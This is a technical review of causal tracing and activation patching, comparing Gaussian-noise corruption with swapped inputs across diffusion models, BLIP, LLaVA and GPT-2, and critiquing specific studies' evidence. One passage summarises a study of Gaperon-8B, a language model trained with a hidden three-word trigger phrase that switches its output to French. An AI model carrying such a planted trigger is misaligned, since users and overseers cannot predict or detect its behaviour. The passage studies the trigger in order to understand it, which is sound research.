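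That shortcut preserves the order of layers within one caption, as long as restoration doesn't make the picture worse, but it makes scores hard to compare between captions. Suppose one caption scores 0.29 in the clean run, 0.21 in the corrupted run and 0.25 after restoration, which gives a recovery score of 0.50. If another caption scores 0.25 in the corrupted run, a layer that restores nothing there also gets 0.25. This could easily happen because CLIPScore covers the whole caption. Noise on "dog" leaves "in a park" intact, so a picture of an empty park still matches part of the text. The recovery score that Kumar S and colleagues computed for CLIP avoids this problem.

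To decide which layers counted as causal, Basu and colleagues asked people to judge whether restored pictures were faithful to their captions, using ten captions per attribute. For each attribute, the researchers took the layers that worked for all ten captions, averaged each layer's CLIPScore, and used the lowest average as the threshold for the full set. This ties the threshold to human judgement but turns a continuous effect into a yes-or-no label, so a layer just below the threshold counts as non-causal even if it repaired much of the picture.

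### Causal layers across the UNet

The causal layers differed by attribute and were spread across the UNet, most densely in the up-block, its final group of layers. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back artistic style, but not objects, colours or actions. Restoring the cross-attention layer in the middle of the network brought back only actions. One of the effective sites for objects was a ResNet layer in the down-block, the first group of layers.

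Cross-attention layers are the only layers that take the caption as input, so Basu and colleagues were surprised that all but one, which mattered for actions, seemed unimportant. The trace is poorly suited to detecting whether these layers matter, because restoring one leaves the other 15 receiving a noisy caption. Similarly, restoring one state in BLIP left later layers attending to a corrupted image. If style enters through two neighbouring layers, restoring either one alone may have little effect.

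### Restoring knowledge or reinserting the picture

Copying a layer's activations at every step may restore the attribute only because it restores the clean picture. Diffusion activations carry image content. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes editing them at chosen positions to control where an object appears. *FreeFlux* (2025) describes an image-editing method that transfers a source picture's appearance by copying its attention keys and values. In some layers, copying all of them suppressed new objects specified in the editing instruction.

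The style result shows the problem most clearly. The UNet's first self-attention layer comes before its first cross-attention layer, so at each step its input depends only on the current latent and the step number, not directly on the caption. If the clean and corrupted runs start from the same noise, this layer's activations are identical in both at the first step. They differ later only because the two latents have begun to turn into different pictures. Copying the activations therefore transfers information about the emerging Van Gogh picture, not the layer's response to the words "Van Gogh". The result still shows that this layer's output carries style more than objects, but it's weak evidence that the layer stores knowledge of the style.

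Basu and colleagues also tried a stronger corruption that bears on this. They replaced the whole caption embedding with Gaussian noise at every cross-attention layer after the restored site. Restoring the ResNet layer in the down-block still produced the right object in the examples they show. They concluded that such activations act as "signatures" that can bypass the caption completely. That is close to saying that the activations contain the picture, or enough of it for the later layers to finish. The test has no scores, however, and the description doesn't specify what the cross-attention layers before the restored site received. If these still read an intact caption, the bypass was only partial. (The paper's main text describes adding noise to the embedding, while its appendix describes replacing it.)

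One way to help separate the two explanations is to take the clean activations from a run that started from different noise. If the dog then appears in the same place and pose as in that run, the copied activations have transferred the picture from that run. Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, used different starting noise when they copied activations between image-editing runs, so that shared noise could not explain what transferred.

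A layer can also be restored for only some of the denoising steps. In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a video of a falling basketball generated by Wan2.1. The ball's path settled by about step 5 of 50. If images behave similarly, restoring a layer from step 6 onwards would mostly add information about the layout already fixed in the clean run.

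A trace could also examine one denoising step at a time. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the GPT recipe to models that generate text by diffusion, but uses a single forward pass instead of the full denoising process. In an image version, all three runs would receive the same latent, and only the captions would differ. The first self-attention layer would then score exactly 0, because its input wouldn't depend on the caption.

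### A single state in the caption encoder

The caption encoder runs once, before denoising starts, so tracing it doesn't involve copying any part of the picture. It has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and an MLP. Basu and colleagues restored one of these 24 layers at one token, then passed the resulting caption vectors to the UNet. For all four attributes, this worked only at the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject. They found the same site in Stable Diffusion v2.1, which has a larger encoder.

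The paper refers to both "hidden states" and layer activations, but the trace probably restored only the output of the first self-attention layer and left the noisy word embedding in place beside it. If the researchers had restored the whole state after that layer, the next MLP, which uses no other token, would have turned it into the clean state after the MLP. Restoring either state would then have given exactly the same picture, and both sites would have been causal, but only the attention site was. Leaving the noisy embedding in place makes the finding more impressive, because the repair did not simply remove the noise.

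Even so, the first layer has an advantage because the noise enters just before it, so a repair there improves the input to all 23 later layers. In this encoder, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the words after "apple" in "a photo of an apple in a room" pick up information about the apple as they pass through the blocks. A repair in the first block lets them attend to a better version of that information in the next eleven blocks, whereas before a repair in the sixth block they have already attended to the damaged version several times.

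This advantage doesn't guarantee a peak in the first layer. In GPT-2 XL, the noise also entered at the word embeddings, yet recovery at the subject's last token peaked in the middle layers. The comparison is imperfect because Meng and colleagues restored whole states in that model. A direct test would add the noise to the hidden states after the first block, or after the fourth, and repeat the trace. If the peak moved each time to the first attention layer after the noise, it would mark where the noise enters. The 2023 paper doesn't report such a test.

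### The editing test

Basu and colleagues did test the site in a way that involved no noise. Their editing method, DiffQuickFix, changes one matrix in a self-attention layer so that the encoder treats one concept as another, such as the robot R2D2 as a generic robot. It chooses the new matrix W to minimise

Σ ‖W k_i − v_i‖² + λ ‖W − W′‖²

where W′ is the original matrix. Each k_i is the vector that reaches the matrix from the concept's last token, and v_i is the output wanted in its place. The first term enforces the replacement, and the second keeps the matrix close to the original. The problem has an exact solution, so an edit takes less than a second.

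Editing the first self-attention layer removed styles and objects and updated facts. The same edit in any of the eleven later self-attention layers changed the pictures little. For outdated facts, such as who is president of the United States, editing the first layer lowered the CLIPScore for the old answer from 0.28 to 0.23 and raised it for the new one from 0.22 to 0.29. Removing 50 artists' styles at once lowered the average CLIPScore for the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21.

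The test shows that the first layer's importance is not just a product of noisy embeddings. But the first layer still has the advantage of being first, because late edits have the same disadvantage as late repairs. By the sixth block, the tokens after "Van Gogh" have already attended to the unedited name several times. The failure of later edits is therefore weak evidence that those layers hold no information about the style.

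The edit's failures also suggest that it mainly changes what a name refers to. After the researchers removed Van Gogh, the prompt "Starry Night painting" still produced his style. After they replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in scenes of Paris. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts remain in the UNet. The encoder site is a good place to interrupt the path from a name to a picture, but that does not mean the model's visual knowledge is there.

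### Newer models, and a change of method

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the noise trace on newer systems and did not find the single encoder state in SD-XL or DeepFloyd. Only about 5% of the layers in SD-XL's UNet were causal, and no layer in DeepFloyd's UNet had a strong effect.

The researchers concluded that a single causal state arises only when a model uses one CLIP encoder alone. SD-XL combines two encoders, so if the noise damages both, restoring one state in one encoder leaves the other's output corrupted. DeepFloyd uses T5, whose tokens attend in both directions, so information about the subject can spread to words on either side, and restoring one token may recover little of it.

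Causal tracing may fail to locate knowledge that a model does have. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidvanathan and Arbour show in GPT-2 that restoring components one at a time can miss those that work jointly and exaggerate the effects of others. The noise could also have been too weak or too strong for some encoders. Neither the 2023 paper nor the 2024 paper gives a noise scale when describing its traces, so differences between models may partly reflect different amounts of corruption.

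The 2024 study therefore dropped the noise. To find which of the UNet's cross-attention layers control an attribute such as Van Gogh's style, its new method, LocoGen, gives a few adjacent layers an ordinary caption without the attribute, such as "a house in the style of a painting", and gives the rest the original caption. If the style disappears from the image, those few layers control it. LocoGen searches for the smallest group of layers that has this effect.

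| Model | Noise trace, caption encoder | Noise trace, UNet | Swapped captions, cross-attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | One state | Many layers | 2 adjacent layers |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | One state | Many layers | 2 or 3 adjacent layers (the paper gives both) |
| SD-XL | No single state | About 5% of layers | 3 adjacent layers for style and facts, 5 for objects, out of 70 |
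| DeepFloyd | No single state | No strong state | A few layers, which differ between prompts |

Five people checked 132 pairs of pictures made with and without the swap, and 92.58% of their judgements confirmed that the attribute had changed.

In Stable Diffusion, the noise trace showed little role for cross-attention layers, yet LocoGen removed a style by swapping the caption in just two of them. These results are compatible because the trace restores one layer while the others still receive noise, whereas LocoGen alters a small group of layers and leaves the rest working normally. LocoGen tests only cross-attention layers, so it can't confirm or refute the trace's results for self-attention and ResNet layers.

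DeepFloyd's null result looks more like a failure of the method than a property of the model. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that determine the words written in a picture, such as the text on a sign. They generated a picture from a caption containing one word and copied in attention keys and values from a caption containing another. In DeepFloyd, only one of the 22 cross-attention layers had a strong effect. Changing it raised the match between the written text and the new word from 0.244 to 0.475 (1 would be a perfect match) and lowered the match with the old word from 0.554 to 0.260. They found one such layer in Stable Diffusion 3 and three in SD-XL. This shows that at least one visible property in DeepFloyd depends heavily on a single layer, though written words are a special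 case and the result doesn't locate styles or objects.

Researchers studying diffusion transformers, which replace the UNet with a transformer, have also favoured ordinary captions over noise. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) ranked blocks in three such models by how strongly the caption's words affected the image tokens through attention. They then gave the top-ranked blocks a neutral caption to check that the concept disappeared. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to localise the styles of about 80% of artists.

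### Noise on image latents

No arXiv paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have corrupted an image latent, or the embedding of an image prompt, with Gaussian noise and then restored clean activations one site at a time. The closest experiment is on video. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, added noise to the output of one transformer block at every denoising step:

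noisy h = h + α · σ(h) · ε

Here h is a token's vector, σ(h) is the standard deviation across its coordinates, ε is standard Gaussian noise and α sets the strength. Scaling the noise to each token keeps α comparable between blocks. Classifiers trained on the model's internal states then rated the finished video's physical plausibility to test whether the noise had reduced it.

The experiment had no restored run, so it tests whether damaging a block matters but not whether a clean block can repair the damage. A large effect would also be hard to attribute to physics alone, because noise in one block reaches every later block and the classifiers might judge a video implausible due to general visual defects.

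Adding noise to latents raises a difficulty that adding it to pixels in LLaVA does not, because a diffusion model is trained to receive a certain amount of noise at each step. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) uses this by adding noise to encoded videos at a range of levels and reading physical quantities from the activations. In a causal trace, noise that matches the step would be an ordinary input, which the model is trained to denoise. Extra noise would be a real corruption, but the model might process some of it as part of the picture. Even matched noise changes which video the model is generating. Esmati and colleagues point out that, with deterministic sampling, each video lies on a single path from one starting noise, and random noise moves the latent off that path. Instead of adding random noise, they ran the sampler backwards to recover the path.

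Models that take an image or earlier video frames as input offer a more natural place to add noise, because that input is separate from the latent being denoised. *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising* (2026) adds noise to the latents of earlier frames during training. With the latents scaled to 1, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 improved the generated video, while stronger noise eventually made it worse. The paper uses the noise in training and guidance to improve generation, not to trace activations.

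Image-editing models could be traced the same way, by corrupting the reference picture. Ge and colleagues studied FLUX.2, which processes the reference picture, the editing instruction and the noisy latent in one sequence, but they blocked attention and swapped activations instead of adding noise. Copying the instruction's activations between runs with different reference pictures transferred colour and style, but not a person's identity. Blocking attention showed that identity passed directly from the reference picture to the new one. A noise trace that restored only the instruction tokens would therefore probably miss this transfer.

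## How noise pushes activations off distribution and distorts effects

Causal tracing assumes that a model's activations in the corrupted and restored runs resemble those it produces on ordinary inputs. If they don't, they are called off-distribution, and restoring an activation may help only because the model is processing an input unlike anything in its training.

Noise can push activations off distribution by changing the length and direction of vectors, distorting attention, and surrounding a restored state with damaged ones. It also removes many features of an image at once, which changes the scores even if every activation stays within its normal range. Most of the direct evidence comes from language models, where researchers can corrupt the same prompt either with noise or by swapping a word.

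### Noise and word swaps in language models

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda traced factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, corrupting them either with noise or with swaps. When they restored several adjacent MLP layers together at the subject's last token, the effect with noise peaked clearly around layer 16. This peak was two to five times as high as with swaps, depending on how many layers they restored. Neither method gave a strong peak when they restored one MLP layer at a time.

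Swaps sometimes produce a sharper peak than noise. On addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, the effects were up to four times more concentrated with swaps, and on multiplication the two methods nearly matched.

Zhang and Nanda also looked for attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, in GPT-2 small. The prompts had the form "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 45. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average.

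| Measure of the effect | Helpful heads found with swaps | Of these, also found with noise | Other helpful heads found only with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| KL divergence (change in the whole output distribution) | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The paper describes the two sets of heads as mostly disjoint, but these counts from its own results show that most of the heads found with swaps were also found with noise. The larger difference is in the extra heads found only with noise. These may be false detections, since earlier studies of this task support four of the heads found with swaps.

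Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps over noise where possible. They suspect that noise puts the model off distribution, but they call their evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory. Golovanevsky and colleagues later cited Zhang and Nanda's study as demonstrating that noise can lead to illusory results, a stronger claim than the study makes.

### Abnormal lengths and directions

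The usual noise, at three standard deviations, makes embeddings much longer and changes their direction. To judge how abnormal this is, an experimenter needs to know how much embeddings at the corrupted site vary between ordinary inputs.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured activations in the language model Gemma 3 after three interventions, one of which added noise. The altered activations had cosines above 0.99 with the clean ones and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. The paper concludes that they stayed within the natural range. The lengths fit that range, but a cosine just above 0.99 might not. In 95% of pairs of ordinary activations, the cosine was at least 0.997, so an altered activation with a cosine of 0.991 would be unusual.

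Length and cosine can also miss damage in directions where clean activations hardly vary. If they have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 1 is trivial in the first and very large in the second. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the activation being tested, μ is the mean clean activation, and Σ is the covariance of the clean activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, flags patched activations with D above 2. That threshold is too low for long vectors unless the library rescales the distance. If clean activations with 768 coordinates follow a normal distribution, a typical one has a D of about √768, or 28. Adding noise with three times the clean standard deviation in every direction would raise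 D to about 88.

Other interventions besides noise also move activations off distribution. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared natural activations with those produced by three other common methods. They used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one cloud of points must move to match another. For all three, the distance between the altered and natural activations was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

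### Distorted attention

Zhang and Nanda examined attention in GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Earlier research had identified name mover heads, which attend to a name and copy it to the output, and S-inhibition heads, which carry information that steers the name movers away from the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" by adding noise or by changing it to "Mary".

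In the clean run, the name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. After the swap, the two names exchanged roles, so "John" received most of the attention. With noise, "Mary" received 0.26 and "John" 0.21.

Zhang and Nanda interpret this split as a sign that noise disrupted the name movers. But noise on the second "John" also hides which name is repeated, so an undamaged head might divide its attention in the same way. Their restoration test is better evidence of disruption. Restoring the S-inhibition heads should have steered the name movers back to "Mary". This restoration raised the logit difference to 1.04 after a swap but only to 0.49 after noise, where 1 is full recovery. The attention weights returned nearly to normal only after the swap, so the noise must also have disturbed the name movers through something other than the S-inhibition heads.

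One head in the first layer normally helps by attending from the second "John" to the first and signalling the repetition. It takes the noisy embedding as direct input, and most of its usual attention pattern disappeared. In the trace with noise, its score had the wrong sign and wrongly indicated that the head was harmful. This did not happen with swaps.

In a vision-language model, an experimenter can compare the attention weights from each word to each patch in the clean, corrupted and restored runs. Nearly even weights could just mean that the picture has become uninformative. Strong weights on patches that normally receive almost none, as a negative multiplier would cause in BLIP, are a clearer sign of distorted processing. If attention is still abnormal in the restored run, the recovery score may be low for that reason, not because the restored site is unimportant.

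### Clean states in a noisy context

A restored run combines states from two different inputs, so the combination can be abnormal even if each part is normal. Grant and colleagues give a geometric example in which all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside it. Swaps can create such mixtures too, but with noise, one part is abnormal even before the states are combined.

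In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) measured how much the surrounding context matters in Gaperon-8B, a language model trained to switch from English to French after a certain three-word Latin phrase. In the corrupted runs, they replaced the phrase's embeddings with either Gaussian noise or the embeddings of common English words. They then restored the state at the phrase's last token and measured how much of the preference for French returned.

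After layer 3, restoration recovered 1% with noise and 47% with ordinary words. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the difference at layer 3 to the attention heads in layers 4 to 7, which combine information from the phrase's tokens. When the other tokens contain noise, these heads cannot combine the information properly, even if the last token's state is clean.

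Noise therefore hid an early effect in this model instead of exaggerating it. A wider gap between the clean and corrupted runs would lower recovery scores, although the paper warns that noise inflates them by widening this gap. The median logit difference between French and English was −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with ordinary words, which also suggests that the gap was narrower with noise. The paper's better evidence of general damage is the model's output, since noise produced degenerate text such as repeated characters and HTML tags in 6 of 10 test cases.

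A mismatch between a restored clean output and its noisy context can also make scores negative. Restoring a single MLP output in layers 5 to 30 gave scores of about −5% to −20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute these scores to the mismatch and do not conclude that the MLPs work against French.

The reverse experiment can show how much a site's effect depends on the rest of the model. The experimenter copies the corrupted activation into the clean run and measures the damage. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes the two directions by what they test. Restoring a clean state tests whether it is sufficient to bring back the answer, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether the clean state was necessary. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference between the two effects the interaction:

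interaction = clean − restored − damaged + corrupted

Here the "damaged" run is the clean run with one corrupted activation. Suppose the probability of "brown" is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run, 0.20 in the restored run and 0.30 in the damaged run. Restoring the site adds 0.10 and damaging it removes 0.50, so the interaction is the difference, 0.40. A standard trace would make this site look unimportant, although the model depends on it when everything else is intact.

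The interaction can be larger when the corruption changes the activations more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two directions' rankings of the attention heads in GPT-2 small, using sentences with names like John and Mary. The rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when they swapped the names and 0.509 when they replaced all the names with unrelated ones. They did not test Gaussian noise, but strong noise also changes activations substantially.

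### Reading the corrupted image again

In BLIP, this problem could shift the apparent location of an effect towards the last layer. Each later layer of the question encoder attends to the corrupted image again and can overwrite a restored state. Eight layers can do this to a state restored at layer 3, but none can after layer 11. This argument is based on the model's architecture, not on an experiment that isolates the cause.

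Suppose each later layer preserves 70% of the repair. Restoration then recovers the following amounts, even if the clean states at all these layers contain the colour equally clearly:

| Layer restored | Later encoder layers | Share of the repair that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 70% |
| 8 | 3 | 34% |
| 5 | 6 | 12% |
| 0 | 11 | 2% |

Suppose the restored state has a length of 1, and a layer normally adds an image contribution of length 0.5 at right angles to it. After normalisation, the restored state's component is 89% of its original size. Palit and colleagues found a sizeable effect only at layer 11, which would require faster loss than this. Noise could cause this faster loss by making the image's contribution too large. If noise makes the contribution five times as long, only 37% of the restored state's component remains after one layer and about 5% after three.

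A swapped image would also overwrite the repair, because later layers would attend to a goat instead of a puppy. But its contributions would be normal in size, so more of the repair might survive. This would fit Golovanevsky and colleagues' finding, from experiments with image pairs, that middle layers mattered in BLIP.

Kulumba and colleagues' result at layer 3 is the closest experimental support for this argument, although Gaperon-8B handles only text and uses self-attention. To test the argument in BLIP, an experimenter could give the corrupted image to one cross-attention layer at a time and the clean image to the other eleven. If corrupting layer 5 alone harmed the answer, the low score at layer 5 in the original trace would not mean the layer was unimportant.

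### Losing more than the queried feature

Noise can change the ranking of sites even when it creates no abnormal activations. Suppose the logit for the correct answer is 2a + 3b, where a represents the queried attribute, such as the cow's colour, and b is a general signal that the image is intact. Both equal 1 in the clean run, so the logit is 5. Noise sets both to 0, while a swap to a similar image changes only a. The recovery score in this example uses the logit instead of the probability.

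| Run | a | b | Logit | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, nothing restored | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Noise, a restored | 1 | 0 | 2 | 40% |
| Noise, b restored | 0 | 1 | 3 | 60% |
| Swap, nothing restored | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0% |
| Swap, a restored | 1 | 1 | 5 | 100% |
| Swap, b restored | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0% |

With noise, the site that carries the general signal ranks above the one that carries the colour, so someone looking for the colour would choose the wrong site. With the swap, restoring b has no effect because b never changed.

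But the noise scores correctly measure something broader, which is whether a site carries any image information that the answer needs. If BLIP must first locate the cow, the sites that carry its position matter to the answer, but a swap between two photographs with a cow in the same place could not reveal them. An experimenter could test how much information a given noise scale removes by asking the model about other features of the noisy image, such as the type of animal or its surroundings.

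The choice of what to corrupt also has a large effect in text. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they missed at least two of the three name movers with both noise and swaps, whichever measure they used. When they instead corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", they found all three using noise with every measure, and using swaps with two of the three measures.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar benefit from broader changes when they inserted corrupted activations into a clean run. Exchanging the names hid all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, but when all the names were replaced with unrelated ones, one of the four ranked second. When they instead restored clean activations, as in causal tracing, three of the four ranked outside the top 26 even with the broader change. Damaging more of the input therefore doesn't guarantee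 that a trace will find every component the answer depends on.

### Whether unusual states give misleading results

An unusual activation does not necessarily invalidate a trace. Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural distribution harmless if changes in that direction don't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Such a pathway could produce the expected answer and make the restored site appear responsible for it.

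In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance can tell the two cases apart. They added artificial pathways to four language models. The pathways had no effect on normal test prompts but became active when an intervention pushed the model's internal states outside their usual range. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to see which successful interventions depended on them.

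Distance from natural activations was a poor guide to which interventions were misleading. A distance measure's score is how often a misleading intervention, meaning one that relied on an added pathway, was further from natural activations than one that did not, where 0.5 is chance. On a task about "he" and "she", two common measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations. Neither scored above 0.62 on any task. The Mahalanobis distance scored from 0.32 in one test to 0.82 in another.

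Liu and Chen propose a different check, which restricts later neurons to the range they have in ordinary runs with the same answer and measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears. The check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the added pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range, but it was less reliable when only the combination of neurons was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one test of an intervention designed to avoid the main known signal. None of these interventions added Gaussian noise to an input, but the same check could show whether recovery in an image trace depends on abnormal activity.

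Some studies have found that the type of corruption makes little difference. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) replaced the outputs of attention heads in a multimodal model to find redundant ones. The method's F1 score on POPE was between 87.69 and 87.84 whether the replacement was Gaussian noise, zeros, uniform noise, noise with extreme outliers or real outputs from another sample. Without the replacement step, the score was 86.89. But similar scores do not prove that each replacement identified the same heads, and the study did not corrupt the image itself.

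Meng and colleagues extended the noise in GPT to tokens beyond the subject. The effects became somewhat smaller but remained concentrated at the subject's last token, even when it was no longer the last corrupted token. Its position at the edge of the noisy region therefore does not explain why the effects peak there.

Later work on factual recall has been less favourable. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the traces with Meng's settings and found that the pattern was less stable and was missing from many individual facts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaced the subject with values chosen to disrupt the model as little as possible, and reported that this located the relevant components more precisely than noise did.

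### Traced locations and successful edits

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing works best at the location where, according to a trace, a model appears to store a fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J could complete. They traced each fact by adding noise to the subject and restoring five adjacent MLP layers, then used Meng's editing method at different layers to make the model give a false answer.

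Tracing scores did not predict where edits would work. At layer 6, the editing method's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing score and the success of its edit was −0.13. At most other layers, it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing scores raised this to only 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how easy the edits were. The average success score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for the tracing scores to explain. Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact. In those tests, the layer alone explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, but the tracing scores still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

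Noise may still have located the facts correctly despite this result. Hase and colleagues argue that a trace shows where the model carries information, while an edit at another layer can override it. They also found no useful relationship between location and editing success when they set activations to zero instead of tracing with noise, so the failure is not specific to Gaussian noise, although zeros can be off distribution too. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, by contrast, edits worked only at the layer the trace identified.

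The tracing scores were most informative when the goal was to make GPT-J give the correct answer to a prompt whose subject was still noisy. In that case, they explained an extra 3% of the variation for simple fine-tuning methods, compared with about 1.5% in the other experiments. Hase and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noisy input, which suggests that the scores partly reflect how the model processes noise.

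## Noise compared with swapping in a similar image

Golovanevsky and colleagues traced BLIP once with Gaussian noise added to the image and once with a similar photograph in its place. Only the last MLP layer stood out with noise, whereas the middle layers stood out with similar photographs. They concluded that noise is unreliable for this purpose. Their results are good evidence that the type of corruption changes which layers stand out in BLIP, but weaker evidence that swapping in a similar photograph identifies the right layers.

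### Building the pairs

In one semantic image pair, a puppy lies on grass in the clean image and a goat lies on grass in the corrupted one. Both images come with the same question, which names both animals, so the experimenter knows which wrong answer to expect. Golovanevsky and colleagues took such pairs from three existing datasets. The last two columns give each model's accuracy on the intact images.

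| Dataset | Contents | What differs within a pair | BLIP | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVO-Probes | Over 48,000 image-text pairs with a labelled subject, verb and object | The subject, the verb or the object | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| MIT-States | Over 53,000 images of objects in various states | The state, such as a modern or an ancient building | 44.6% | 67.8% |
| Facial Expressions | 35,887 greyscale photographs of faces, 48 pixels wide | The emotion | 66.1% | 79.3% |

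They traced 500 questions per dataset, all of which BLIP had answered correctly. The correct option came before the word "or" in half of them and after it in the other half, so that a preference for one position would not dominate the average. They also ran traces with corrupted text, replacing both options in the question with wrong ones of the same token length. This is a form of symmetric token replacement, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* recommends for text.

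Palit and colleagues had restored the whole state at a question token. The new study restored only the output of a single module (an MLP, a self-attention layer or a cross-attention layer) at one question token. Its score was the probability of the correct answer after restoration minus the probability under corruption, without dividing by the drop that corruption caused.

### Last layer or middle layers

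When Golovanevsky and colleagues swapped the image, restoring MLP outputs in BLIP's question encoder had its main effect in the middle layers. With noise, only the last layer had a sizeable effect. Restoring self-attention raised the probability most at the correct option's token with a swapped image, but not with noise.

They also found that the maps from image pairs partly resembled those from text swaps. Both had long horizontal bands for the MLPs, where one token mattered across many layers, and vertical bands for self-attention, where one layer mattered at many tokens. However, swapped text shifted the MLP effects towards earlier layers. This is unsurprising, since swapped text damages the option words before the first layer, whereas a swapped image reaches them only through cross-attention.

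The paper's text extends the noise result to LLaVA, but the published heatmaps don't clearly support this. The caption for one set of noise heatmaps names BLIP and SVO-Probes, while the caption for the other names SVO-Probes but no model. The appendix also says that noise points to "later layers", which is less specific than the last layer. It is safest to conclude only that the paper demonstrates the contrast for BLIP on SVO-Probes.

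### How far the heatmaps support the conclusion

Both traces used the same model, restored modules, tokens and score, so the difference in their results must come from the corruption. But noise and a swapped image differ in several ways, not only in naturalness.

Golovanevsky and colleagues do not state the noise scale or the average probabilities in the corrupted runs, so the noise and the image swap may also have differed greatly in strength. Suppose BLIP gives "puppy" a probability of 0.80 on the clean image. Swapping in a picture of a goat might lower this to 0.05, while adding noise might lower it only to 0.40. A module that restores a tenth of the drop then raises the probability by 0.075 after the swap but by only 0.04 after noise. Because the score is not normalised, the middle layers could look faint on the noise map even if they restored the same share of the drop. This difference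 in strength would shrink every score by the same factor, so it could not create a peak in the last layer, but it could hide smaller effects elsewhere.

The comparison also relies on how the heatmaps look. The paper describes no measure of how much they differ, such as a correlation between the two sets of layer scores or the share of the total effect in the middle third of the encoder. It also describes no test of whether the difference exceeds the variation between samples.

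It is also unknown which layers BLIP uses for these questions. Golovanevsky and colleagues partly fill this gap by citing studies in which middle layers mattered in other transformers, including Meng's work on GPT. These studies make a middle-layer result plausible, but relying on them means judging a method by whether it gives the expected answer. Much of the cited work also concerns syntax and facts in text models, which don't have to connect words to images. Planting an artificial mechanism at a known layer, as Liu and Chen did in language models, would test the two corruptions more fairly.

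Some of the study's evidence depends less on the corruption. One cross-attention head in BLIP's layer 3, counting from 0, linked the correct option to the part of the image that showed it. In the face photographs, it linked the emotion word to the mouth. BLIP therefore seems to attend to relevant parts of the image well before the last layer, which counts against Palit's suggestion that vision might not matter until then. This evidence doesn't show which MLP layers matter, and an attention pattern alone doesn't show that the answer depends on it.

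Even if both maps are accurate, they may measure different things, because noise can remove much more than the animal's identity. Swapping in an unrelated photograph, such as one of a kitchen, would help test this, because it would remove as much relevant information as strong noise but remain a natural image. If only the last layer stood out again, the maps probably differ because of how much information is removed. If the middle layers stood out again, the noise itself might be the cause.

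### An unusual set of questions

BLIP's 16.1% accuracy on SVO-Probes is far below the 50% expected from guessing randomly between the two options. This is at least partly because answers had to match exactly, including capitalisation and verb form. If BLIP was right at least half the time when it repeated one of the options exactly, it must have given some other answer to at least two-thirds of the questions.

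The 500 traced questions therefore come from a minority in which BLIP repeated the correct option word for word. These may be questions with simple nouns, or ones where BLIP tends to copy a word from the prompt. Both traces used the same questions, so the selection cannot explain why their results differed. But it limits what either trace can show about how BLIP usually answers, particularly since the most important token was often the option BLIP had to repeat for the question to be selected.

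A second selection problem arises if BLIP also answers "puppy" when shown the goat, because the swap then hasn't corrupted anything. Salazar and colleagues avoided this by keeping only pairs in which the model answered correctly for both images, while Golovanevsky and colleagues do not describe such a check. They say that BLIP answered the selected questions correctly but don't mention a separate selection for LLaVA, so it is also unclear whether LLaVA answered them correctly.

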